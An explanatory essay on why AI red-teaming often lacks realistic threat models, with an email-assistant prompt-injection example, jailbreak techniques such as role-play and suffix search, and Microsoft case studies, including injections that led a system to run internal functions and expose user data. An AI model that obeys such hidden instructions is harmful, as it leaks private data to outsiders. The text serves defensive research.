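# Threat modelling in AI red-teaming: why realistic threat models are often missing and how real-world threat intelligence could supply them

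## What a threat model is and what AI red-teaming took from cybersecurity

AI red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI model or system to find its weaknesses and fix them. A threat model should come before the attack. It specifies which system is under test, who might cause harm through it, what those people know and can do, which route they would take and what harm would follow. AI red teams took their name and much of their attitude from computer security. They took less of its habit of writing threat models, a shortcoming that *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) criticises, based partly on a review of the published literature.

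### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as red. The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s by having independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems.

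In a cyber red-team exercise today, people with hacking skills try to get into a particular organisation's network or premises. Unlike ordinary bug-hunters, they imitate a specific attacker or type of attacker. Sinha and colleagues describe how the team works out that attacker's goals, resources and usual methods, and then behaves as the attacker would. Security people call this adversary emulation. Teams do it mainly because a big organisation has far more possible ways in than they can try, so they concentrate on the ones a real intruder would probably use. Before the exercise starts, the team and the system's owner agree on rules of engagement, which cover scope, legal protection, reporting and the threat model, so the owner knows in advance whom the team will imitate.

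AI red-teaming developed more loosely. Microsoft's AI red team was set up in 2018 and first looked for traditional security holes and for inputs that evade older machine-learning classifiers. Many more people heard the term in August 2023, when thousands of attendees at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to prompt eight language models into misbehaving, for instance by stating a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a (fake) credit card number. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out soon afterwards that this might involve no hacking. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* reports some experts' view that trying out prompts is closer to stress-testing software than to breaking into a network.

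Official definitions did little to make the term more precise. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", usually by teams that "adopt adversarial methods". Feffer and colleagues call this definition strikingly vague. A team could satisfy it without deciding which adversary to imitate. CSET (2025) still described AI red-teaming as less clearly defined than red-teaming in cybersecurity, with no agreement on what it means to "break" a model.

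Some of this looseness is justified. Cyber red teams worry mainly about harm to an organisation, whereas a chatbot can harm the person using it without any intruder being involved. Many weaknesses in AI models also have no known fix, while a small code change often fixes an ordinary software vulnerability. Some people conclude that AI needs its own kind of red-teaming, and that the cyber version would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the AI or the software around it. For threat models specifically, the objection seems to require only a broader definition of who the actor can be and what counts as harm, and at least one published scheme already broadens both.

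### The parts of a threat model

That scheme comes from Microsoft. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) calls it a threat model ontology, meaning a fixed list of what a description of an attack has to contain. Its main parts are System, Actor, TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures), Weakness and Impact.

An example from CSET, in a survey of red-teaming tools, shows what goes into each part. A company connects a language model to its core functions. The resulting assistant can read, write and send email, and it can see private company data. CSET has its own column headings, but its example fits Microsoft's terms without much forcing:

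| Part | What it means | The email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The end-to-end model or application under test | A language model that can read, write and send email and see private company data |
| Actor | The person or persons whom the red team emulates | An attacker with some knowledge of the assistant, who wants the private data |
| TTPs | The methods that the red team uses, from the broad stage of the attack down to the exact steps | Instructions for the assistant, hidden in an email |
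| Weakness | The vulnerability that makes the attack possible | The assistant follows instructions that it finds in its reading matter |
| Impact | The downstream effect of the attack | The company's finances, customer details or plans become public, or somebody uses them against it |

An outsider might send an employee an ordinary-looking email with an extra line in it, perhaps in white text on a white background. When the employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the assistant treats the extra line as an instruction, looks up the customer list and emails it to the outsider. The employee has made no mistake that anyone could have warned against, and the outsider didn't need to break into the company's network.

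The entry under Actor is still rather vague. "Some knowledge" could describe a stranger who has read the product's help pages or a former employee who used the assistant every day for a year and knows what the company calls its files. These two people would write quite different emails, so a red team has to choose which one to imitate.

The Actor need not be hostile. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that their scheme does not assume bad intent, and their team also emulates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. CSET describes a case in which a general chatbot gives false legal advice to someone with no legal training, who relies on it in court and is fined. This case has a System, a Weakness and an Impact, but the only "method" is asking a question.

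Impact comes last in the scheme, but the Microsoft team recommends starting there and working backwards to the paths that could lead to it. A team that starts from an attack technique may well get it to work but then struggle to say whom it would harm.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Security researchers break the description of a hostile actor down further, into goal, knowledge and capability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses this division in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For generative AI, NIST (2025) lists four attacker goals: stopping other people from using the system, making it serve the attacker's purposes instead of its own, obtaining private information, and getting around the owner's restrictions on its use.

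Threat models describe an attacker's knowledge on a range from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and works through the same inputs and outputs as any other user. A gray-box attacker falls in between, for example by knowing how a model is built but not having its weights. NIST calls the white-box assumptions very strong and says the main reason for making them is to test against the worst case.

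Capability is what the attacker can control or access. For generative AI, NIST lists control over some of the training data, the model's parameters, and resources the model will read, such as documents and web pages, as well as the ability to query the model.

The outsider in the email example wants private information, has roughly black-box knowledge, and controls only the text of a message, which anybody with an employee's address can send. The outsider cannot query the company's assistant, which is a large practical limitation because it rules out trying a hundred wordings on the real system to see which one works. A red team that tests the assistant this way is imitating a different attacker, perhaps a dishonest employee.

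Some researchers add further dimensions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes persistence, which distinguishes a single attempt from a campaign over many sessions. Here, an attacker could send a single email or send one every week until one succeeds.

A threat model can be very exact. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models under a written threat model. The attacker may alter one tool response, such as a single search result, or a small set of unimportant files. It may not alter privileged files, such as the one that holds the user's standing instructions to an agent. It gets a limited number of black-box queries, and the developers usually insert its attack in a fixed place so that it cannot win by cheating. They intend this attacker to be realistic, and for many settings it may be. In the email case, however,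 it has an unrealistic advantage because it sometimes sees the target's full working after an attempt, which a stranger writing to a company would not. Because the assumptions are written down, readers can notice this advantage and allow for it.

### Fair tests and failures

CSET says a red team needs this detail because the threat model determines which tests are "fair game" and what it means for an output to be harmful. It compares the choice to a bank testing its vault. A bank worried about cat burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about a smooth talker gives it personnel files, since carrying lockpicks would only make the staff suspicious. If the bank tests against the wrong kind of thief, passing the test gives it a false sense of security.

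With the outsider as the Actor, sending the assistant a malicious email is a fair test, but rewriting its settings is not, because the outsider has no means of doing so. Rewriting the settings would be fair under a threat model with a disloyal administrator. The assistant fails the test if private data reaches the attacker, even if its replies are polite. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about agents in general, noting that one that answers politely while leaking data through a tool passes a test for harmful text but fails a test for harmful action. A rude email summary would embarrass the vendor, but it isn't the harm this threat model covers.

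Testers also have to decide what separates a failure from a near miss before they start. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), language-model agents operate a simulated plant, and an attack succeeds only if the plant loses one of its safety functions. The benchmark logs blocked actions, alarms and degraded functions, but doesn't count them as primary successes. The system under test includes a filter on the agents' actions and a mock console for human approval, so a message that tricks an agent into issuing a dangerous command doesn't count as a success if the filter stops the command.

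One system can need several threat models. CSET observes that a tool for tricking the email assistant into leaking data does not fully represent the risk that the assistant, while working for a well-meaning user, wrecks the company's digital infrastructure on its own. The two cases involve different people and different harms. Buyers therefore need to know whom a vendor red-teamed its assistant against, not only that it did so.

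### The vocabulary of attacks and attackers

People often confuse two common kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to play a character who has no rules, then ask the character for instructions the chatbot just refused to give. In the form of prompt injection that matters for the email assistant, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. The extra line in the outsider's email is an example. NIST calls this form indirect, to distinguish it from cases where the user types the overriding instructions. It says the attack works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, a flaw similar to the one that has let attackers slip commands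 into databases for decades. The attacker in an indirect prompt injection is a third party and the victim is often the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

Red teams usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. If a team sends the assistant 200 emails containing hidden instructions and the assistant leaks company data in 30 cases, the rate is 15 per cent. The figure depends on the judge, which is often another language model; CSET found AI scorers in over half of the evaluation tools it examined. The rate for the same emails would be higher if the judge also counted summaries in which the assistant only repeated the hidden instructions.

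The remaining terms come from the study of real attackers. Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016), in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, define threat intelligence as information about threats that somebody has combined, analysed or interpreted to support a decision. A report that a certain criminal group uses a suspicious server, targets payroll departments and usually starts with a fake invoice would meet this definition, but the server's internet address alone would not.

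Tactics, techniques and procedures describe an attacker's behaviour at three levels of detail. For the outsider, the tactic might be getting data out of the company, the technique might be a prompt injection by email, and the procedure might be the exact steps, including the fake invoice, the wording of the hidden line and the domain of the reply address.

The two traditions use the term TTPs slightly differently. Johnson and colleagues mean an actor's behaviour, which somebody has to find out, while the Microsoft ontology means the methods the red team uses. Whenever possible, Bullwinkel and colleagues match these methods to ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods kept by the research organisation MITRE. But a team can't learn from a catalogue entry whether the attacker it has in mind would use that method against this system. It could fill in every part of the ontology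 from its own imagination and end up with a complete, precise threat model that describes no real attacker. Sinha and colleagues accept speculative threat models as a way to discover new kinds of attack, but for deciding what to test first they want attacker profiles built on threat intelligence and on usage records from the running system.

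## How often threat models are missing, and why

The most direct evidence comes from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Its researchers compared the stages of an engagement mentioned in 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. According to a summary by Sinha and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the review, none of the AI papers mentions pre-engagement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or cyber exploitation. All 99 describe an attack on an AI component, which none of the cyber papers does.

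In pre-engagement, a red team and the system's owner settle the rules of engagement, including the threat model. In scanning, the team looks for possible ways into the target, and in vulnerability analysis it decides which are worth trying. Cyber exploitation means getting in through an ordinary software flaw. A team testing the email assistant would probably start by typing prompts if it skipped these stages. If it followed them, it would ask the company whether it worried more about strangers or disloyal staff, and then look at the mail server and the login page as well as the model.

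The count of zero out of 99 is weaker evidence about threat models than it looks. The stages fit cyber red-teaming, where a client hires a team. An academic who publishes a new jailbreak has no client to plan with, but may still describe what the attacker can see and do. Such a paper could count as missing pre-engagement even though it has a threat model of sorts. Sinha and colleagues also don't explain how the reviewers chose the papers or decided that a paper had mentioned a stage, and a slightly looser rule could change the result. The numbers do support the claim that published AI work rarely, if ever, describes the procedure cyber teams use to arrive at a threat model.

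Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming* (2025), a security company's summary of the SEI review, reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct prompt attacks, 5 per cent looked at the databases from which a chatbot retrieves documents, and 1 per cent looked at the pipelines that supply training data. It also puts the share of jailbreaking attacks at 85 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with 93 out of 99, so these figures are best treated as approximate. If they are roughly right, most of these papers consider only an attacker who types into a chat box, and leave out attackers like the outsider in the email example, who never sees it.

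### What other reviews found

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues examined 104 research papers and six public red-teaming exercises, including tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. In the six exercises, broad aims such as finding "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones such as investigating risks to national security. Developers chose broad aims hoping testers would look for many kinds of harm, but testers with little time sometimes kept returning to the same kind because it was easy to produce.

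The research papers made different assumptions about what an attacker can do. Some assumed an attacker who can only send prompts. Others assumed one who can poison the training data, or who has enough computing power to search for strings of characters that defeat a model's safeguards, or who can run a copy of the model without its safety training. Feffer and colleagues sorted the papers by the threat model "implied or specified" in each, so they had to infer some of the threat models, but they don't say how many.

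They also use "threat model" to mean mainly the risk being evaluated, with less emphasis on the attacker. They found that 69 of the 104 papers dealt only with risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that they expect everyone to recognise, such as leaks of private information. This is a problem even under their narrower definition, because a team that tests for disputed risks can easily end up with outputs that some people find acceptable in context.

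Two reviews from November 2026 update parts of this. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from the main computing and AI venues. Of these, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let the model that judged the outputs decide what counted as harmful. Harm is only one part of a threat model, but probably the easiest to write down, and almost a third of the papers didn't define it. The search covered papers published up to June 2025 and may have missed preprints and industry reports. One person initially coded each paper, although two authors then checked all the codes together.

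This is the closest thing to a rate in the literature discussed here. It also comes from a separate research group. The 2024 review, the SEI review and the other 2026 review are not really independent confirmations of one another, because Feffer, Sinha and Hoda Heidari, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, worked on all three.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and studied the instructions given to testers. One exercise simply asked people to "make the AI behave badly". Others named a single area of risk and broke it down into categories. The paper identifies thirteen ways in which instructions vary, including their length, the time allowed and the testers' expertise, but the attacker's identity isn't one of them. The researchers drew up the list by reading the instructions,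 so they would probably have noticed if many of them had named an attacker to imitate. Instructions for automated testers do usually begin by assigning a role, but the example given is "expert red-teaming assistant", which describes a tester rather than an attacker.

Their findings suggest that the SEI counts slightly understate one element of pre-engagement in AI red-teaming. Instructions for human testers frequently include rules about what not to do.

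*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, cannot show how often threat models are missing, because it included only studies with enough detail to characterise the attacker's assumed abilities. That rule would have excluded any study that left those abilities out entirely. The review does confirm that some studies of attacks on agents state their assumptions about the attacker.

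These reviews cannot establish what companies do in private. Feffer and colleagues warned in 2024 that their conclusions rested on what companies had disclosed, and only half of the six exercises they reviewed led to the publication of specific examples of bad behaviour. A company may have good reasons to keep its threat model private, since describing the attack it fears most in detail would help an attacker. Microsoft's ontology shows that at least one large company has a written scheme, but other companies may have better ones or none. Feffer, Qian and colleagues found that some public reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions, so readers cannot judge how careful the exercise was.

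### Three failures

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams often fail to do rigorous, practical threat modelling. They name three common failures: looking only at the AI model, ignoring easier ways to achieve the same end, and speculating about threats without grounding them in real-world threat intelligence.

With the email assistant, a team that looked only at the model would check whether it obeys hidden instructions, but not whether the mail software lets it send a customer list to an unknown address. A team that ignored easier paths might spend weeks perfecting the hidden text when a fake login page would have got an employee's password in an afternoon. A team that speculated might prepare for tampering with the model's training data without checking for evidence that people who steal customer lists do this.

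The evidence for these three problems is uneven. Figures support the claim of a narrow focus on models, at least for published papers, and Majumdar and colleagues independently criticise a narrow technical focus. They add that companies tend to test systems they have already built, whereas red-teaming began as a way to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out. For the neglect of easier paths and the lack of threat intelligence, Sinha and colleagues rely on other critics, including Apruzzese and colleagues in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). These expert judgements seem plausible, but nobody cited here has counted how many red teams they apply to.

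The reviews also don't record why teams leave out parts of the threat model. For most of the causes below, the sources document a condition, such as a tool or a company policy, but its effect on threat models is an inference.

### A contest over small gains

Javier Rando, a machine-learning security researcher at ETH Zurich, blames academic incentives. In *Do Not Write That Jailbreak Paper*, a 2025 post for ICLR Blogposts, he argues that jailbreaks have become a new ImageNet competition. Researchers competed for years to classify ImageNet's labelled photographs slightly more accurately, and Rando thinks jailbreak researchers now compete in the same way for slightly higher attack success rates. For example, people keep publishing new fictional scenarios even though everybody knows that role-play can defeat a model's safeguards. He points out that the field still measures robustness with GCG,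 an early method that searches for a suffix to add to a harmful request, and has little use for the marginally better versions that followed.

Rando gives no figures, but the 2026 reviews fit his description. Wan and colleagues found that 66 of their 76 papers reported an attack success rate, and Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, call it a standard metric across the literature. According to Feffer, Qian and colleagues, nearly all papers on automated red-teaming specify the harmful requests and vary the attack algorithm, so that any improvement can be attributed to the algorithm. A researcher can do this kind of work with a list of requests and a judge, without specifying an attacker who has a motive. However, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) proposes a framework in which a success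 rate has to refer to an explicit threat model.

Defining the harm may also make a red-teaming exercise look less successful. Feffer, Qian and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises, rewrote them into 45 versions and gave each version to the same attacking model. It made 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models, and instructions that defined the harm led to lower success rates. If this holds generally, a lab that competes on success rates does worse when it states this part of its threat model. But there were only five original sets of instructions, and they differed in other ways too, so the definitions may not have caused the lower rates. The experiment also didn't test whether researchers leave definitions out for this reason.

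Rando records three replies to his argument:

- Researchers are poor judges of their own work's impact, and tend to think that their paper is the one worth writing, so reviewers should help decide. Rando agrees that this is hard, but still thinks that posts like his encourage people to reflect.
- Incremental papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely accepts this, but would prefer those people to work on more promising problems where they can.
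- Deployed systems really are getting harder to break. He accepts this too, and attributes most of the progress to closed products with many components. A determined attacker can still break all of them in some way, he says, and their secrecy makes it harder to understand why.

The reply about incremental work seems the strongest of these, because a student can learn a lot from making a small improvement to a known attack. But that isn't a reason for the resulting paper to leave out who would benefit from the attack.

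Sinha and colleagues cite Rando to support their diagnosis, but they want researchers to pay more attention to real-world harm, whereas Rando mostly wants researchers to find new kinds of vulnerability. He praises work that manipulates a model's internal representations, which an ordinary user of a closed chatbot cannot do. A paper could fully meet his standard and still describe an attacker that no company is likely to face. His argument is therefore a better explanation of why so many papers are alike than of why their attackers are unrealistic.

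### Attackers without natural limits

Part of the difficulty is technical. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with the image classifiers that researchers attacked in earlier work. The standard attacker of an image classifier could change each pixel only slightly, typically by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. This limit ruled out changes that aren't attacks, such as replacing a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog and getting the answer "dog". It also meant that researchers were all testing against the same attacker.

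Jailbreaks have no such obvious limit. A model should never give out certain instructions, whatever the user types, so any input is a legitimate attack. Researchers have also begun to let attackers retrain the model or remove parts of it. Prompt injection has the same problem, because an attacker can hide instructions in almost any text the system reads. Rando and colleagues say this makes a reasonable threat model harder to establish.

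They also record the opposite view, that the old pixel limit was a toy constraint and researchers dropped such limits to study real attackers, who don't respect them. Both sides have a point, but they are arguing about which texts an attacker may write. A threat model can allow any text and still be specific about the attacker. The outsider in the email example may write anything, but only in an email, and without seeing how the assistant responds. The technical difficulty therefore helps explain why researchers lack a standard attacker for comparing models, but it is a poor reason for a team testing one particular product to leave its attacker undefined.

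AI red teams may also have a different aim. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the field as lacking a coherent theoretical foundation and infers from existing practice that its main objective is "coverage", meaning a view of all the harms a system could cause. A team seeking coverage has less reason than a cyber red team to choose one attacker.

AI red teams can't cover every risk, and in practice they choose among them on grounds other than a threat model. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) concludes that current work tends to reflect risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory requirements or have caused public controversy. None of this is evidence that anyone is likely to attack in that way, though the reasons are understandable, and a company facing a regulator can hardly ignore them.

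### Tools that come with an attacker

A red team's tools can also give it a threat model it did not choose. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* examines 23 tools, of which 18 can run tests on a model and five only help testers, for instance by writing prompts. CSET argues that each tool's technical features amount to a built-in threat model because they determine which systems a team can test and which attackers it can imitate.

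The tools fall between two extremes. Benchmark-style tools, such as NVIDIA's Garak, run a fixed set of prompts through a ready-made process and can produce an attack success rate. Garak focuses on attackers who use oddly formatted prompts to make a model disregard its earlier instructions. A team can run many tests this way with little effort, but a fixed set of prompts may miss an attacker who adapts over a long conversation. A developer also has to add each new attack, and many of the tools have no active developer.

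Evaluation harnesses, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, provide software for running tests but leave most of the content to the team. A team could use one to build a test around the outsider's emails, with a mock inbox and a fake customer list, but it would have to write the code and supply the data itself. CSET notes that people without the skills to do this may have to accept the developers' built-in threat models even when they use a harness. The companies that most need ready-made tools may therefore be the least able to notice when those tools test for the wrong attacker.

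CSET found the 23 tools through contacts in the field, so they aren't a representative sample. It documents how the tools work but didn't watch red teams use them, so the claim that teams adopt a tool's attacker by default is an inference. Wan and colleagues provide some support for it, because they found a similar habit with data. Of the 76 papers they reviewed, 53 reused an existing list of risks. The papers most often reused AdvBench, a 2023 set of 520 harmful requests. AdvBench treats harm as a violation of the model's safety rules, so a paper that borrows it gets a list of forbidden outputs that doesn't specify a victim or an attacker. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a bank's chatbot, which testers should probe with banking questions to get a meaningful score.

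Sinha and colleagues see the connection the other way round, treating the limits of the open-source tools as a reflection of poor threat modelling. They describe the tools as largely research code that ignores most of the software around a model. Both accounts could be right, because a researcher might release code written to attack a model for a paper, and a company's red team might later use it and adopt the researcher's assumptions.

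### Systems that outsiders cannot obtain

A realistic threat model is of limited use to researchers who don't have a realistic system to test. Rando and colleagues say that measuring prompt injection properly requires an agent with working tools in an environment that resembles real use. For simplicity, many studies simulate the environment and use another language model to judge whether the attack worked. Some newer set-ups measure success precisely, but they also tend to rely on simulation, and adding new tasks to them takes a lot of work. If researchers test a commercial product instead, other teams may be unable to repeat the test, because developers change their products without notice and often patch an attack soon after someone reports it.

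Models are much easier to get than the systems companies deploy them in. Feffer, Qian and colleagues could use five open-weight models for their experiment, but a company's mail system, with its permissions, filters and staff, isn't available to download. This would explain why academic papers so often test the model alone, and it has perhaps the clearest mechanism of the proposed causes. Rando and colleagues document the obstacles but don't show that removing them would lead researchers to write better threat models. Writing a threat model takes very little effort, after all, and a researcher who has only a model can still say which attacker would have that kind of access.

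### Little legal protection for outsiders

Sinha and colleagues, citing a 2024 position paper by Shayne Longpre and others, say that leading AI providers' usage policies often do not protect good-faith security researchers. An outside researcher who wanted to imitate a criminal closely might have to open several accounts or carry on after a warning, and could lose access or face legal action. Sending a list of prompts from one account, or testing an open-weight model at home, is safer. It is a reasonable guess that these risks influence which attackers researchers choose to imitate, but only the gap in the policies is documented, at least as of 2024.

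Poor reporting arrangements also deprive later teams of material for their threat models. Sinha and colleagues describe a method of extracting training data from language models. Its discoverers disclosed it to OpenAI, which patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models with the same one. Better coordination might have prevented this. According to Adversa AI's summary of the SEI review, only 8 of the 99 AI papers reported responsible disclosure, which means warning the developer so that it can fix a problem before others exploit it.

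Legal risk and lack of access cannot explain how companies test their own products, because their employees have permission to attack the system and can test all of it. Five of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied in 2024 were companies' tests of their own models, and broad aims were still more common than specific ones.

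## Testing the whole system instead of the model alone

A threat model has to specify where the system under test begins and ends. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Scale AI, distinguishes between a model, a product and a system. A model is a trained neural network. A product is an application that puts a model to use through a web page or a programming interface. A system is a product together with its surroundings, including monitoring, engineering staff and users.

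In the email example, the model is a neural network that the company probably rents from an AI developer. The product is the assistant, including its web page, its access to mailboxes and its ability to send messages. The system also includes the employees who use the assistant, the engineers who would get an alert if it did something odd, and anyone outside the company who writes to it.

A team testing the model would paste the outsider's email into a prompt and check whether the model follows the hidden instruction. To test the product, the team would send the email to a trial mailbox and see whether a customer list gets out. A test of the system would also show whether anybody noticed, and how long they took to cut off the assistant's access.

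People use the word "system" inconsistently. In Microsoft's ontology, "System" can mean a bare model, while *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts memory, monitoring and human operators as parts of a "large language model system". When a vendor says it did system-level testing, a buyer still has to ask what the testing included.

Wang and colleagues want red teams to prioritise the wider boundaries because an action can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Saving a password in a browser may be safe on a personal computer but not on a public one, and someone who sees only the click can't tell which it is. Similarly, the email assistant might send the customer list to the sales director every Monday. This would be a leak if the address belonged to someone else, but the model may have no information about who owns it.

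### Six ways to lose a customer list

The customer list could leak through at least six parts of the assistant. The flaws below are hypothetical, but all are familiar kinds.

| Part | Possible flaw | How the list gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Web front end | The page runs code hidden in an email that it displays | The code copies the list from the employee's open session |
| Login | A password is enough to get in | The outsider steals a password with a fake login page and asks the assistant for the list |
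| Data stores | The search index ignores access permissions | The outsider takes over a temporary worker's account, which should not reach the list but does |
| Tools | The email tool sends any file to any address | Anyone who gains control of the assistant can have it send them the list |
| Model | It follows instructions in text that it should only summarise | The hidden line in the outsider's email tells it to send the list |
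| Monitoring | The logs keep full copies of the assistant's answers, and all IT staff can read them | The outsider breaks into one IT account and finds the list in the logs |

A test of the model alone would find only one of these six flaws. Even then, a model that obeys the outsider can leak the list only if it has the email tool to send it. Monitoring also fails if nobody reads the alerts, and a leak through any of the other parts can then go on for months.

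*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) analyses a similar case, a healthcare assistant with access to patient records. It uses attack–defence trees, which start from an attacker's goal and branch into the steps that could achieve it, with defences attached to the steps they make harder. In a simplified tree for leaking records, the attacker must first gain control of what reaches the model, either as a malicious user or by intercepting someone else's connection, and can then inject a prompt. Nagaraja and Bahsi used the standard scale for software vulnerabilities to rate how easy each step was, then combined the ratings along each path.

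The researchers found that conventional attacks, attacks on the machine learning and manipulative prompts often came together in a few main paths with shared choke points. A defence at a choke point can work against several kinds of attack. The email assistant's email tool is one choke point. A rule against sending files to unknown addresses would obstruct both an outsider who hid a line in an email and one who stole a password, although the one with the password could still read the list on the screen. However, the study only modelled attacks, and where no published vulnerability matched a step, the researchers based the rating on their own assumptions.

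### Microsoft's case studies

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Some of the products were models alone, and others were copilots, plugins and other applications built around models. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five of the operations as case studies.

One of them involved a video-processing application built on generative AI, which used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. The testers scanned the application's services, uploaded a malicious playlist file and checked the responses for details of internal resources. The flaw, called server-side request forgery, lets an outsider make a server send requests to parts of a network that are closed to the public. An attacker could also have used it to gain higher privileges. The application's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an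 isolated environment without access to network resources. The attack didn't depend on tricking the AI model, and retraining the model would not have stopped it.

Some AI security research would leave this case out. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* includes general software flaws only when a language model changes the attack's route or impact. That limit is sensible for a survey, but a red team that adopted it could have missed a way into Microsoft's product.

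Another operation exploited both the model and the software around it. The testers first used prompt injections in a language with little training data to identify internal Python functions. They then hid instructions in material the system would read, which got it to write a script that ran those functions. Running the script gave the testers private user data. The attack needed both a model that followed hidden instructions and an application that let the resulting code run, so fixing either might have stopped it.

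Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a flaw that other researchers found in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. These services encrypted their replies, but an eavesdropper could still learn the length of each token (a word or piece of a word) and use the lengths to reconstruct the reply. The weakness was in how the services transmitted the text, so only a more secure transmission method could address it.

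These examples show that an ordinary flaw can matter more than the model, but they don't show how often it does. In the other four case studies, the Microsoft team attributes the weakness to the model or its training:

- A vision model often complied with harmful instructions when testers wrote them across an image, though it usually refused the same requests as text.
- Testers jailbroke a language model and connected it to speech software to make an automated scammer.
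- A chatbot held conversations with testers who played users in distress.
- An image generator drew people such as "a secretary" and "a boss", and testers labelled their genders in 50 images per prompt.

Microsoft chose its case studies to illustrate lessons, so four out of five can't be read as a rate either. Its published figures divide operations into safety and security, which doesn't show whether the flaws were in models or in the surrounding software. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a similar gap in earlier studies of AI applications, which typically didn't separate flaws in ordinary software logic from those that involved the language model.

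Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, reports finding mostly familiar security mistakes in AI systems, such as access tokens with wider permissions than they need. One example is the Salesloft Drift incident, in which attackers broke into one environment, stole credentials connected with a chatbot and used them to reach other systems and sensitive data. Van Tuyl gives no counts and works for SpecterOps, which sells this kind of testing. Van Tuyl's impression is plausible for companies that build applications around somebody else's model, as most organisations do. Developers that train their own models probably face more risks within the model itself.

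### When other layers stop the attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that model-only testing can also mislead in the opposite direction, because an attack that works on a model may not work on the finished product. Facebook's spam detection, as described in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), is a good example from before today's chatbots. Academic researchers typically imagined a spammer who altered a picture until a classifier accepted it, but at Facebook that kind of classifier was in the last of four layers.

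The top layer checked for automation, such as bots and scripts. The next checked whether the account had obtained its access legitimately, since most abuse came from fake or stolen accounts. The third checked for behaviour unusual for normal users, such as acting much too fast. Only the bottom layer, where deep learning was most useful, checked whether the content broke the rules. A spammer had to get past all four layers, and few events reached the bottom one.

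Suppose a researcher finds a way to alter pictures that fools the content classifier 90 per cent of the time. If the earlier layers stop 95 of every 100 pictures a spammer posts, only five reach the classifier, and four or five get through. The classifier is weak, but far less than 90 per cent of the spam would appear on the site. (These numbers are invented because Apruzzese and colleagues don't give Facebook's.) The spammer would also struggle to refine the pictures by testing them on Facebook, because the early layers were partly meant to block repeated attempts.

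Machine learning was still important at Facebook, where every layer combined it with other techniques. Facebook's paper *Deep Entity Classification* describes a system that used machine learning to catch abusive accounts that had evaded traditional detection. The system looked at the people and things connected to an account, which are harder for a spammer to alter than a picture. Gmail's spam filter also combined several methods, including a reputation system and a deep-learning classifier, according to *Attacks against machine learning*.

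The comparison with spam is limited because the outsider in the email example needs to get the customer list only once. A spammer has to reach many people, so a defence that stops 95 per cent of spam is mostly effective. Wang and colleagues similarly think that, for AI safeguards, refusing every harmful request is critical only where one response could do outsized damage. For harm that builds up over many requests, a provider can monitor whole conversations, ban persistent abusers and patch weaknesses as it finds them. Before dismissing a weakness in the email assistant's model, a red team therefore has to check whether the company's other defences would stop this attack the first time.

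### What model tests are good for

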